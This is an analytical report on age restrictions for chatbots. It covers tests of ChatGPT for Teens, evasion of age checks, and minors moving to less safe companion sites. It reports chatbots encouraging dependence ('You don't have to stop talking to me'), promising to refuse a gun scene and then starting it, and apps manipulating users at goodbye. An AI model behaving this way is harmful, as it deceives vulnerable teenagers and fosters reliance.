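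Age tokens reduce the number of checks, but a user must still pass the first one. The Age Check Certification Scheme considers facial estimates unsuitable for lasting digital credentials because they are only probabilities. A dependable token would therefore usually require a document, and people without documents still couldn't get one. A token on a shared family tablet also shows only that someone in the household is an adult.

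A service could also avoid asking most people's age by applying its protections for young people to everyone by default. Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, recommends this, partly because harmful conversations affect adults too. A minor whom the system failed to identify would then lose little or no protection. But adults who want the unrestricted service would have to prove their age. In the example, that could be all 900 adults, instead of the 45 whom the system wrongly flagged as minors.

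## What happened when OpenAI joined age prediction to a teen version of ChatGPT?

OpenAI runs two versions of ChatGPT instead of applying one set of protections to everyone. On August 18, 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which combines age prediction with new rules for the model and new controls for parents. Seven weeks later, Common Sense Media published a test comparing teenagers' accounts before and after the launch.

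### What the teen version changes

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes the product of that name as a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to someone aged 13 to 17. The product is not a separate app or model. Teenagers who give their true age get it automatically. Those who claim to be adults get it only if age prediction later places them under 18.

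OpenAI's earlier rules for minors already blocked romantic and sexual roleplay. Under the new rules, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to avoid all romantic language and not to encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that the ban covers terms of endearment. The model also should not act out a violent scene in the first person, even a mild one.

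Other protections require a parent to link an account to the teenager's. The parent can set Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints and questions instead of answers. The parent may also get an alert if the teenager seems to be in danger. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers assess serious concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before an alert goes out. The alert names the type of concern but does not include the conversation. Either person can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does. The new rules for the model still apply to teenagers without a linked account, but nobody gets an alert about them.

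### Replies to teenagers in crisis

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, had been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts since July 13. After the launch, it ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts from August 25 to September 28. It sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each period.

Before the test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers sent these from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent, then recorded what each reply offered.

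| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

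The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six replies and could easily be chance. The ten-point falls, about 20 replies each, are harder to attribute to chance. Still, a reply that sends a depressed teenager to a psychiatrist may be adequate without a hotline number, so the 74% figure is probably the best single measure. By that measure, ChatGPT offered no crisis resource in about one in four cases where the psychiatrists wanted one. It missed the institute's 95% standard both before and after the launch.

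Results varied by subject. After the launch, the share of ChatGPT's replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression prompts and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, while the share offering any resource stayed at 88%. This looks like a change in which subjects prompt ChatGPT to give a hotline, rather than a general decline. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which called for one.

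The clinicians who reviewed the replies thought much of the advice was sound, and in some areas better than before. In one series of prompts about an eating disorder, ChatGPT would not give a minimum calorie count, recognized signs of physical danger and repeatedly urged the girl to tell her mother. But the replies had become harder to read, going from about an eighth-grade level to nearly a tenth-grade level, even though they were half as long. Before the launch, almost every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13% contained one afterward.

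The teen version may not have caused these changes. Some may come from GPT-5.6 Sol, the August model that did worse on self-harm in one of OpenAI's tests. The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of the teen settings from the effect of a change in the underlying model. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods would have helped, because a new model would probably have changed those replies too.

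### Roleplay and friendship

ChatGPT refused all of the institute's requests for romantic or sexual roleplay. It had also done so before the launch, so the result shows that an earlier protection held up. ChatGPT sometimes went along with less explicit prompts. When a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as a romantic partner would. It also said it would not act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, then began the scene in its next sentence.

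The rules against implied feelings seem to have made little difference. The institute sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar subjects from accounts registered as 13 and 17, and the replies before and after the launch were mostly equivalent. ChatGPT still named a favorite color, which is probably harmless, and told a teenager that it liked their chats. More worryingly, when a tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me," as it had before the launch.

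OpenAI's own test scores on emotional reliance look much better than the institute's results. Both can be correct, because the institute objected to any language that suggested preferences, moods or constant availability, and OpenAI's graders may not treat all such language as encouraging dependence. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who said the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one. The institute's evidence supports Torney on friendship, but the crisis replies did change, though not always for the better.

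### Teenagers registered as adults

Those results all came from accounts registered with a teenager's age. To test age prediction, the institute also created several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and used them as young teenagers might. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations, summer camp and middle-school homework, and eventually told ChatGPT that they were 13.

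ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but moved none of the accounts to the teen version. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026), a member of the testing institute, quotes one reply that began "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." The earlier audit of five chatbots had found the same gap between what a model can work out from a conversation and what the company does about the account.

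According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI replied that age prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately uses several signals. The seven-day test shows that someone who repeatedly says they are 13 can spend a week in the adult version, but it was too short to show that the system would never have identified these users. OpenAI said such users get some extra protection while they wait (though less than in ChatGPT for Teens), but the testers saw no sign of it.

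OpenAI has good reasons not to reclassify an account because of one sentence, since an adult might write "I'm 13" in a story or when asking a question for a child. It could instead apply the teen rules to that conversation while it gathers more evidence. A mistake would then inconvenience an adult only slightly, and a real 13-year-old would not have to wait two weeks for the teen rules to apply.

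### Parental alerts

The institute tested alerts on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account before the conversation began. Testers played four invented teenagers, one who was suicidal, one who was harming herself and two who had eating disorders. Every conversation included explicit disclosures, and the longest lasted an hour, but no parent account received an alert.

The institute received only four alerts in its other crisis tests, which ran for weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two after the launch arrived within an hour. None of the four gave the time of the conversation. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on the severity of a single one. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework would have little protection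 the first time they mentioned suicide.

When OpenAI reviewed a draft of the findings, it offered another explanation, that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. It added this detail to its help pages only afterward. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company's argument that "the bulk of their testing" may have finished before the controls were active. The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Fowler maintains that alerts also failed well after the three hours had passed.

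The delay may explain many of the missed alerts, but not those on accounts linked for longer. The institute doesn't say how many of those accounts there were, so it is unclear how much they weaken OpenAI's case. Even if the delay explains most of the missed alerts, it is a problem for families, because a parent who links the accounts after noticing something alarming may get no alert that evening, when the danger could be greatest.

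Sending more alerts would not necessarily make teenagers safer. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and an alert to him might have put her in danger. Human review can catch some false alarms, but it takes time. OpenAI warns parents that alerts are not real-time monitoring and may take "up to a few hours" to become available after accounts are linked. It has also begun to introduce alerts for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends a teenager's account over a threat of violence.

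### Study Hours, Quiet Hours and breaks

Teenagers can easily avoid Study Hours by deleting the "@study" that ChatGPT adds to each message during the scheduled period. When the testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. OpenAI told Fried that it had intentionally made Study Hours flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. That is a reasonable choice for a study aid, but a parent could easily assume that teenagers can't bypass the schedule.

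Quiet Hours block ChatGPT, but the testers got around them by changing the device's time zone. This failure is clearer because the feature's purpose is to keep the teenager out. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, testers saw only two break reminders, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions spread across several chats, which suggests that the reminders depend on the length of a chat rather than the time spent on ChatGPT.

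### How far to trust the test

Common Sense Media is an advocacy group as well as a tester, and it called for OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the protections work. According to ABC News, it also receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. These interests conflict. The group did not oppose the idea at first. On the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky, a pediatrician who advises the institute, called separate versions for minors "the right direction" in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* and listed what they wanted to test.

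The method has more important limits. Testers pretending to be teenagers may give clearer or stranger clues than real teenagers, and few of them send hundreds of crisis messages from one account. ChatGPT's memory was on, so earlier messages may have affected later replies. The institute also did not measure how often its graders agreed. The test is good evidence that particular failures can happen, but weaker evidence of how often they happen to real users.

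OpenAI, which has data on real users, told Fried that it showed hotline resources to under-18 users more often during the test period. That figure could rise simply because more teenagers used ChatGPT or more of them wrote about suicide. To answer the institute, OpenAI would need to publish the share of serious disclosures that led to a hotline or another referral, before and after the launch.

### When to improve the gate and when to improve the adult version

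A combined response protects minors in two ways. The age check sends some of them to the teen version, and the rest depend on how well the adult version treats them. Let *r* be the share of minors whom the service recognizes, *t* the share of risky messages to which the teen version responds adequately, and *a* the same share for the adult version. The overall share of minors' risky messages that get an adequate response is then

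P = r × t + (1 − r) × a

Suppose, for illustration, that r is 80%, t is 95% and a is 85%. If 100 minors each send one risky message, 80 reach the teen version, where 76 get an adequate reply. The other 20 reach the adult version, where 17 get an adequate reply. Overall protection is therefore 93%.

Each extra point of r adds t − a points of protection, because the additional minors recognized move from the adult version to the teen version. Each extra point of a adds 1 − r points, because it helps only the minors whom the age check misses. A one-point improvement in the adult version therefore helps minors more than a one-point improvement in the age check whenever 1 − r is greater than t − a. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what a five-point improvement in each part would add.

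| Illustrative case | r | t | a | Protection | Gain if r rises 5 points | Gain if a rises 5 points | Gain if t rises 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good gate, good adult version | 80% | 95% | 85% | 93% | 0.5 points | 1 point | 4 points |
| Good gate, poor adult version | 80% | 95% | 40% | 84% | 2.75 points | 1 point | 4 points |
| Poor gate, good adult version | 30% | 95% | 85% | 88% | 0.5 points | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |

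A better age check helps minors more when the adult version responds badly, and adds little when that version is already fairly safe, because the minors it catches were not much worse off there. When most minors are already in the teen version, improving that version helps them most. The formula leaves out adults, who also benefit from a better adult version but may lose access to some material if OpenAI makes its age check stricter.

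The test results can't provide the values for this formula. The 33% and 23% figures for hotlines both come from accounts registered to teenagers, so they measure the teen experience at two different times. To estimate *a*, someone would have to send the same prompts from adult accounts and score the replies.

The delay in age prediction also affects *r*, which should count messages and not just accounts. If OpenAI eventually identified every minor who had claimed to be an adult, but took two weeks each time, teenagers who sent messages at a steady rate would still send half of their first four weeks' messages to the adult version. Their *r* for that month would be 50%, even though the system had made no lasting mistakes.

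The three values are also not independent. Teenagers who lie about their age may be more likely to seek out risky conversations, which would make the adult version matter more than a count of users suggests. A stricter teen version could also give more teenagers a reason to lie. In the first illustrative case, stricter rules might raise t from 95% to 99% but lead so many teenagers to claim to be adults that r falls from 80% to 50%. Overall protection would then fall from 93% to 92%.

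## Do excluded users stay out, and where do the others go?

Stricter rules for teenagers can lead more of them to claim to be adults or move to other companies' products. Someone who loses access to all or part of a chatbot can evade the restriction, switch to another service, use whatever the company still allows, or stop using chatbots. Many people probably do more than one of these, for example by keeping a secret account while trying a rival service. Restricting access reduces harm mainly when people stop or switch to something safer, so its value depends on how many do.

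The best evidence on evasion comes from social media and other websites, because Britain and Australia have recently required age checks there and researchers have surveyed the children affected.

### Getting past the check

Internet Matters, a British nonprofit, surveyed 1,270 UK children aged 9 to 16 and their parents about the early effects of the country's Online Safety Act. Gioino (2026), in *Gen Alpha is using makeup to pass age verification tech online*, reports that 32% of the children admitted bypassing an age check within a two-month period. The most common methods were giving a false birth date (13%), using someone else's login (9%) and using someone else's device (8%), none of which needed technical skill. Only 53% of the children said a service had recently asked them to verify their age, so the rate among those who faced a check may be well above 32%.

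About 26% of parents had allowed their child to bypass a check, and most of those had actively helped. Some may have known the rule but disagreed with it because they thought the service was suitable for their child. A company can't easily enforce an age limit when a parent is willing to use their own face or ID to get the child past the check.

Australia went further than Britain. Since December 10, 2025, its law has required large social media platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

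In March 2026 the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, surveyed 1,050 Australians aged 12 to 15. More than 60% of those who had accounts before the social media ban still had access to at least one (Rogelberg 2026, *Most Australian teens admit the social media ban isn't working*). The foundation is not neutral, as its chief executive cited the result in arguing that Britain should not copy the ban yet, but figures from the regulator, eSafety, are similar. Its *Under the new age restrictions* describes a survey of 898 parents in January and February. About seven in ten children who had used social media before the ban still had an account on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok, and about half still had one on YouTube, according to the broadcaster SBS.

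*Early days, early insights* (2026), from the regulator eSafety, compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 in late 2025 with their answers about three months after the law took effect. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used one at all, with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%.

Among the children who had an account at the start, about 71% still had one three months later. Another 19% had lost their accounts but kept using a restricted platform without one, for instance by watching videos as a guest. Only about 6% had not used any restricted platform in the previous four weeks. Of all the children surveyed, 5% had acquired an account they did not have before the ban.

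Most of the children who still had accounts had not evaded the restrictions in the usual sense. When eSafety asked them why they still had one, half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said that an age check had got their age wrong. More than a third had an account that listed their age as 16 or older. Fewer had used a trick or someone else's ID (12%), had a parent's help (11%) or used a VPN to hide their location (7%). Children could give more than one reason. The headline figures of 60% or 70% therefore measure how many children remained on the platforms, and a smaller share had to do anything to stay.

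Some platforms also made evasion easy by letting under-16s repeat the same age check until they got the result they wanted, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from the regulator eSafety. If a check wrongly passes 6.7% of underage users on each try, and the tries are independent, about half would pass within ten tries. Real tries are not independent, since the same face tends to produce similar estimates, but a company that allows unlimited attempts will still wrongly pass more underage users than its supplier's tests suggest.

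A separate academic study, *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and again three months into it. More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Between 15% and 19%, depending on age group, used a fake account, and only 2% to 3% used a VPN or similar tool.

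The study did find weak evidence that the ban had some effect. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 or over, whom the law does not cover. But use may have been changing at different rates in the two groups anyway. Barnes and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing adolescents just below the age limit with those just above it. They found no clear difference, but they had so few participants near the limit that the margin of error for daily use ran from 92 percentage points in one direction to 83 in the other. The study therefore can't rule out either a useful or a harmful effect.

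### From social media to chatbots

These percentages are for social media or the web in general, so they shouldn't be read as evasion rates for chatbots. The methods of evasion carry over more readily. A child can lie about their birth date to a chatbot that relies on a declared one, and can borrow a parent's ChatGPT account as easily as a parent's Instagram account. Children also reveal their ages in conversation, which gives chatbot companies another way to detect them, but so far companies have made little use of it.

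Moving elsewhere is probably easier for chatbot users than for social media users. A teenager who leaves Instagram for an obscure rival won't find many friends there, but a companion chatbot works with only one user. Someone can describe a favorite character to another service within minutes, although the new version will lack the shared history. The Australian law also covered ten major platforms, whereas Character.AI acted on its own when it closed open-ended chat to minors, so they could go to any competitor that still allowed it.

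That shared history could also make some users more determined to stay. A teenager who has talked to the same character every night for a year may try harder to get back in than one who has lost access to a video feed. Surveys of social media users can't show which of these tendencies is stronger.

Children don't seem to have replaced social media with AI companions in the first few months of the Australian ban, as some had feared they would. eSafety found no statistically significant change in how often children used chatbots. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, between 23% and 40% of each age group said they were spending less time with AI companions since the ban, and 8% to 12% said more. Those ranges include participants aged 16 and over, whom the ban doesn't cover, so something else may explain the decline.

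Children reported using some other services more. The share using messaging apps at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and use of Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. eSafety describes these increases as early signs that use is shifting to other services, but warns that they may be ordinary fluctuation. The survey had no comparison group, and its two rounds fell at different times of the school year.

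### Using the features that remain

A company that withdraws one feature hopes users will settle for the others. Character.AI's under-18 users could still make videos and stories with its characters after losing access to chat. Techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban* reproduces a report by The Verge in which the chief executive acknowledged that users spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on such features than on chat. Some of the heaviest young users were allowed hour-long chats for a few more weeks, according to Sherwood News.

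A company that removes one feature may also leave a similar one available. When Meta paused its characters for teenagers, it let them keep using its general assistant, and teenagers use general assistants for companionship too. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, collected Reddit posts about young people using AI for emotional support, roleplay, romance or friendship. Among 996 posts from teenagers' forums that named a product, 62% named Character.AI and 28% named ChatGPT. A teenager who loses a companion character may therefore take the same problems to an assistant. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the developer has trained the assistant to respond, so a company that removes a companion feature still needs to fix how its assistant behaves.

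The remaining service may also close. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, it warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if no buyer would keep it running, which would have left adults as well as minors looking for alternatives. The winning bid makes a shutdown less likely.

### Small sites that recruit former Character.AI users

After Character.AI closed its chats to minors, teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, and small developers went there to find them. For *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed dozens of companion and roleplay sites and interviewed four people who had built one. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven from Canada in January 2026, said that people were leaving Character.AI and that he was "totally trying to capitalise on it." He said his core users were roughly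 16 to 25 years old. Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI in Paris in three weeks, kept a list of more than 40 Reddit pages where he could promote it.

Many of these sites asked for no proof of age beyond a ticked box, so a 15-year-old whom Character.AI had correctly identified as a minor could enter as an adult with one click. Some sites drew users with characters built around incest, bullying, coercion and self-harm, including a popular one that was looking for a "perfect suicide partner."

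The sites vary. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the roleplay app AICHIKI from Romania, reviews flagged content with his wife and had raised the app's stated minimum age from 13 to 16. But he told the Bureau that stronger age verification would only drive users away. If he is right, a small site that checks ages properly will lose users to one that doesn't, as Character.AI did.

Privacy can be worse on these sites too. Seewa AI told users that it encrypted all conversations, yet Campo could read every one and see the photographs users uploaded. The site had tagged about a third of those photographs as "intimate." Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter in London, also read his users' chats. Most were romantic or sexual roleplay, and he thought his users were fairly young, but the site collected no data on their ages. A teenager who moves to such a site can end up sharing private conversations with a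 stranger, while a large company at least has formal rules for handling them.

OpenCharacter also let people connect models they chose, including open models with their safeguards removed, which Luong said would "pretty much say anything" a user wanted. The safety training that Character.AI and OpenAI give their own models doesn't protect a teenager who uses one of these instead.

Small sites have strong reasons to keep the users they recruit. Seewa AI offered ten free messages a day and then charged for more. If someone stopped replying for several days, the site sent an automated email based on their last conversation, with lines such as "I miss you." But large services do similar things, so a fringe site may not be worse in every way than the service a teenager left. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analyzed 1,200 goodbyes on the six most-downloaded companion apps, including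 Character.AI, and found emotional manipulation in 37.4% of the replies.

### How many users have moved?

The Bureau has good evidence that some users move to other sites and that some of those sites are dangerous, but it can't tell from its interviews how common this is. Seewa AI had fewer than 400 users. Luong put OpenCharacter's total at 100,000, which is large for a site run by one person but equivalent to less than 5% of the 2.1 million US Character.AI accounts registered to minors. But there are dozens of other sites, and some users went to bigger uncensored services.

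The broadest figure is 46 million to 91 million UK visits a month to 110 AI companion sites, estimated in an analysis linked to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization. If every visitor came once a day, that would be about 1.5 million to 3 million users. Most of them may be adults, and many may never have used Character.AI. There is also no matching estimate from before the ban on minors. The figure shows that excluded teenagers have a large market to turn to, but it doesn't measure how many did.

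Ordinary traffic data don't show whether excluded minors moved to rival products. Sherwood News points out that Similarweb, which estimates website visits, does not report under-18s separately. A rise in visits to a rival could come from adults who disliked Character.AI's new age checks, from advertising or from growth in the whole industry.

The Reddit posts are only slightly more helpful. Among teenagers' posts that named a product, Janitor AI appeared in 2.6% and PolyBuzz in 2.0%, far behind Character.AI. These figures are weak evidence of how many teenagers use the alternatives since the ban, because Berkane and colleagues combined posts from January 2023 to July 2026, and fewer than eight of those 42 months came after it. Parents named PolyBuzz more often, in 11% of their posts that named a product, but that was only seven posts. The post identifiers are available, so someone could divide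 the collection at November 2025 and see whether mentions of rivals rose.

### When displacement cancels the benefit

The effect of a restriction depends on how many people move and how much worse off they are afterward. Suppose that a company excludes a group of users who each suffer, on average, one unit of harm a month from its product. Let *m* be the share who move to another service, and let *k* be the harm per user there, as a multiple of the original. If everyone else stops and suffers no further harm, the average harm after the restriction is

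k × m

The restriction lowers total harm only if this is less than 1, or *m* is less than 1/*k*. If the other services are three times as harmful, the restriction helps only if fewer than a third of the excluded users move. With 1,000 excluded users, total harm falls from 1,000 units to 600 if 200 of them move, and rises to 1,500 if 500 do.

Evaders complicate this. Let *e* be the share who get past the check and stay, and let *q* be their harm per user, again as a multiple of the original. The condition becomes

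q × e + k × m < 1

If evaders are no worse off than before, *q* is 1. With 40% evading and *k* at 3, the restriction helps only while fewer than 20% of all excluded users move. That 20% is still a third of the 60% who left. Evaders who are treated the same as before don't change whether the restriction does more good than harm, but they limit how much good it can do.

Evasion can also leave people worse off. A 14-year-old who tells ChatGPT that they are 19 gets the adult version, without the teen rules or parental alerts. Parents may also be less likely to know that their child is using the product. In the Australian evaluation, the share of children on social media whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the ban. Companies may also put less effort into protecting children who are not supposed to be there. Rogelberg reports that the Australian Child Rights Taskforce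 raised this concern about the ban. The table uses a *k* of 3 throughout and shows what happens if evaders suffer 1.5 times as much harm as before.

| What 1,000 excluded users do | Total harm if evaders are no worse off | Total harm if evaders suffer 1.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| None evade, 200 move, 800 stop | 600 | 600 |
| None evade, 500 move, 500 stop | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 400 evade, 100 move, 500 stop | 700 | 900 |
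| 400 evade, 200 move, 400 stop | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 700 evade, none move, 300 stop | 700 | 1,050 |

In the last row, harm increases even though nobody has gone to a worse service.

The value of 3 is an illustration, because nobody has measured *k*, which is an average over different destinations. If half the people who move go to a general assistant that is half as harmful as the original, and the other half go to a companion site that is three times as harmful, *k* is 1.75 and the restriction reduces harm as long as fewer than 57% of excluded users move. If most go to an assistant that is less harmful than the original, *k* could be below 1, and the restriction would then reduce harm even if everyone moved.

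A count of users can also mislead, because harm is unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose the 100 most attached of the 1,000 users suffer half of all the harm, or five units each. If those 100 move to services three times as harmful and the other 900 stop, total harm rises from 1,000 units to 1,500, even though only 10% of users have moved, well below the supposed limit of a third. The change in total harm depends on how much of the original harm was suffered by the users who move, and the most attached users are probably the most likely to look for a replacement. Use of these products is certainly uneven. Luong told the Bureau that OpenCharacter's average user spent about 30 minutes a day on it, while the top 1% spent three to four hours.

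### Friction and the users who never start

Supporters of age limits reply that a restriction can be worthwhile without keeping everyone out. The Australian government compared its social media ban to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Many teenagers drink despite such laws, but having to find an older friend or a shopkeeper who won't check their age puts some of them off. Similarly, some teenagers who lose a chatbot will decide it isn't worth the trouble to find another, create an account, perhaps pay, and rebuild the character.

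Friction can have a large effect when sites impose it. Barnes and colleagues cite British evidence that access to pornographic websites fell by 30% to 50% after age checks began. Not all of that fall is people giving up, because VPN subscriptions surged at the same time, in some cases by more than 1,000%, and a VPN can make a user appear to be in another country. The fall also probably includes adults who could have passed the check but didn't want to hand over an ID or a selfie. Still, it is a much bigger change than the Australian ban produced in its first three months, when half of the children who still had accounts had met no check on at least one platform.

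This makes the Australian figures a poor test of what a well-enforced restriction could do. Jacqueline Nesi, who studies adolescents at Brown University, told Fortune that the early results mean the ban's current implementation isn't working, not that the ban is "the wrong choice." She also argued that restrictions are more likely to hold if teenagers have other ways to meet the needs that drew them online. That condition is hard to meet for a lonely user of a companion chatbot.

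The argument about new users is more persuasive. Someone who has never talked to a companion chatbot has no character to miss and less reason to look for a replacement. Suppose the original product causes one unit of harm per user. If a restriction leads 400 of its 1,000 existing users to move to services three times as harmful and the rest to stop, their total harm rises from 1,000 units to 1,200. Suppose also that another 300 teenagers would have started using the product, but under the restriction only 30 start anywhere, all on the worse services. Their total harm is then 90 units instead of 300. The restriction prevents 210 units among new users, slightly more than the 200 it adds among existing ones. The balance improves over time as existing users grow up and more would-be users never begin.

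Changes in Australian norms are consistent with this argument. In eSafety's evaluation, the share of children who thought it quite or very true that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. The share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. These are changes in belief, and actual use fell by much less. Norms may also matter less for companion chatbots, which people usually use alone. A teenager might join Instagram because everyone at school has it, but is more likely to try a chatbot out of curiosity or loneliness.

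To separate these effects, researchers would need to recruit teenagers before a restriction begins, record which services they use, and follow them alongside a similar group that keeps its access. The Australian evaluation will include smartphone tracking data and will survey families until late 2027. By then, children who were too young for social media in 2025 will have reached the age at which they would have joined before the ban. The evaluation has no group of Australian under-16s outside the ban, so it will have to rely on comparisons with older teenagers or other countries.

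For chatbots, Character.AI may have the most useful records. It reduced minors' access in stages and let some heavy users keep chatting for weeks longer, so researchers could compare people who lost access at different times. They could roughly estimate evasion by counting those who quickly opened new accounts as adults, and count those who kept visiting without chatting to see how many settled for the remaining features. The comparison would have to account for the users with extra time already being unusually attached. Researchers could then estimate part of *k* by running the same simulated conversations on Character.AI and on the sites that recruit its users, although this would miss harms such as lost sleep or leaked chats.

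Such a study would need sensitive data about children. The sale of Character.AI excludes all data associated with under-18 users, which protects their privacy but may also make it impossible to obtain the best evidence of where they went.

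## What do users lose when access is removed?

A teenager who loses access to a chatbot and doesn't look for another is safe from further harm by chatbots, but may still be worse off. They may lose future benefits such as comfort, entertainment or writing practice. They may also find it painful to give up something they depend on. Someone who occasionally used a chatbot to invent stories mainly loses the future benefits, while someone who relies on one character for comfort may experience both the lost benefits and the pain.

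### What teenagers did with Character.AI

In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied Character.AI's official server on Discord, an online chat service, before the company closed open-ended chat to minors. They analyzed 4,172 self-introductions, along with 148 posts in which under-18s discussed their characters or asked for changes to the product. Half of those who introduced themselves said they were 13 to 17, and about a third gave no age. Of the 2,110 who said they were under 18, 59% had created at least one character.

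Many of these teenagers used the characters to make up stories. They ran adventures with several characters in one chat, had soldiers from a video game open a bakery, or tried out ideas for fiction they wrote on the website Wattpad. One teenager's plot grew to the length of three books. Others enjoyed breaking rules by insulting the characters or acting out crimes. Some used "comfort bots" for exam nerves, breakups or moving house, and some made copies of themselves or characters that let them explore their gender. The teenagers often switched characters as their tastes changed.

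People who join a product's fan community are unusually keen on it, and they may not mention uses that embarrass them. Romantic characters were popular on Character.AI but rarely came up, and Blake and colleagues acknowledge that stigma may be why. Even these enthusiasts complained that characters made unwanted romantic advances, including in scenes where the user was playing a child. So the study shows that minors had good uses for the product, but not that those uses were typical or free of the harm that worried the company's critics.

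For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) started with a much larger collection, 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They used keywords and a language model to pick out posts about attachment to chatbots that seemed to come from teenagers, then analyzed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Nobody verified the posters' ages. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model was right about 95% of the posts it labeled as teenagers', but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have found.

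Some posters said they had tried out new pronouns with a chatbot before using them with people, or rehearsed telling a crush how they felt. One found panic easier to describe through a roleplay scene than directly. Several accepted limits for younger users and a block on sexual material, but objected that age restrictions aimed at sexual risk also took away creative and emotional support. One said an app had helped them manage their mental health, but they had lost access to it because they were still a minor.

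These objections favor fixing the behavior over closing the feature, if the fix works. In one case from the same collection, a chatbot kept using sexual language after the user said they were underage. A company that can't reliably stop this has a reason to restrict more than the sexual content, even though some teenagers will lose something useful.

### Dependence and failed attempts to quit

Comfort and dependence can be hard to separate, because a teenager who feels better after talking to a chatbot has a reason to return whenever they feel bad. In the Drexel University study, Namvarpour and colleagues looked for six signs of behavioral addiction in 318 Reddit posts by teenagers who used Character.AI. The signs include withdrawal (distress when not using the product), tolerance (needing more of it for the same effect) and relapse. The posts date from January 2023 to April 2025, and one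 post could count in several rows of the table.

| What the teenager described | Share of the 318 posts |
|---|---|
| Frustration at their own use | 18.9% |
| Strong attachment to characters | 13.5% |
| Putting Character.AI ahead of everything else | 12.6% |
| Using it to cope with distress | 12.3% |
| Asking for advice on how to quit | 11% |
| Quitting and then going back | 4.7% |
| Using it as a creative outlet | 3.1% |

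Namvarpour and colleagues found little creative use and Blake and colleagues found a lot, largely because the first team searched for signs of overuse and the second read Discord posts where fans show off their characters. Neither sample can be used to estimate how many teenagers benefited from Character.AI or how many struggled to stop using it, but both groups clearly existed, and some teenagers belonged to both.

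A ban might work for a teenager who has deleted the app several times and reinstalled it. The Drexel study slightly supports this. In 17 posts, teenagers said they had left because new filters made the chats dull or frustrating. But in 18 posts, they said they used Character.AI less after making friends, starting a relationship or becoming busy with other things. Filters can make a chatbot less attractive, but they don't provide the company that some of these teenagers lacked.

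### Reactions to losing a companion

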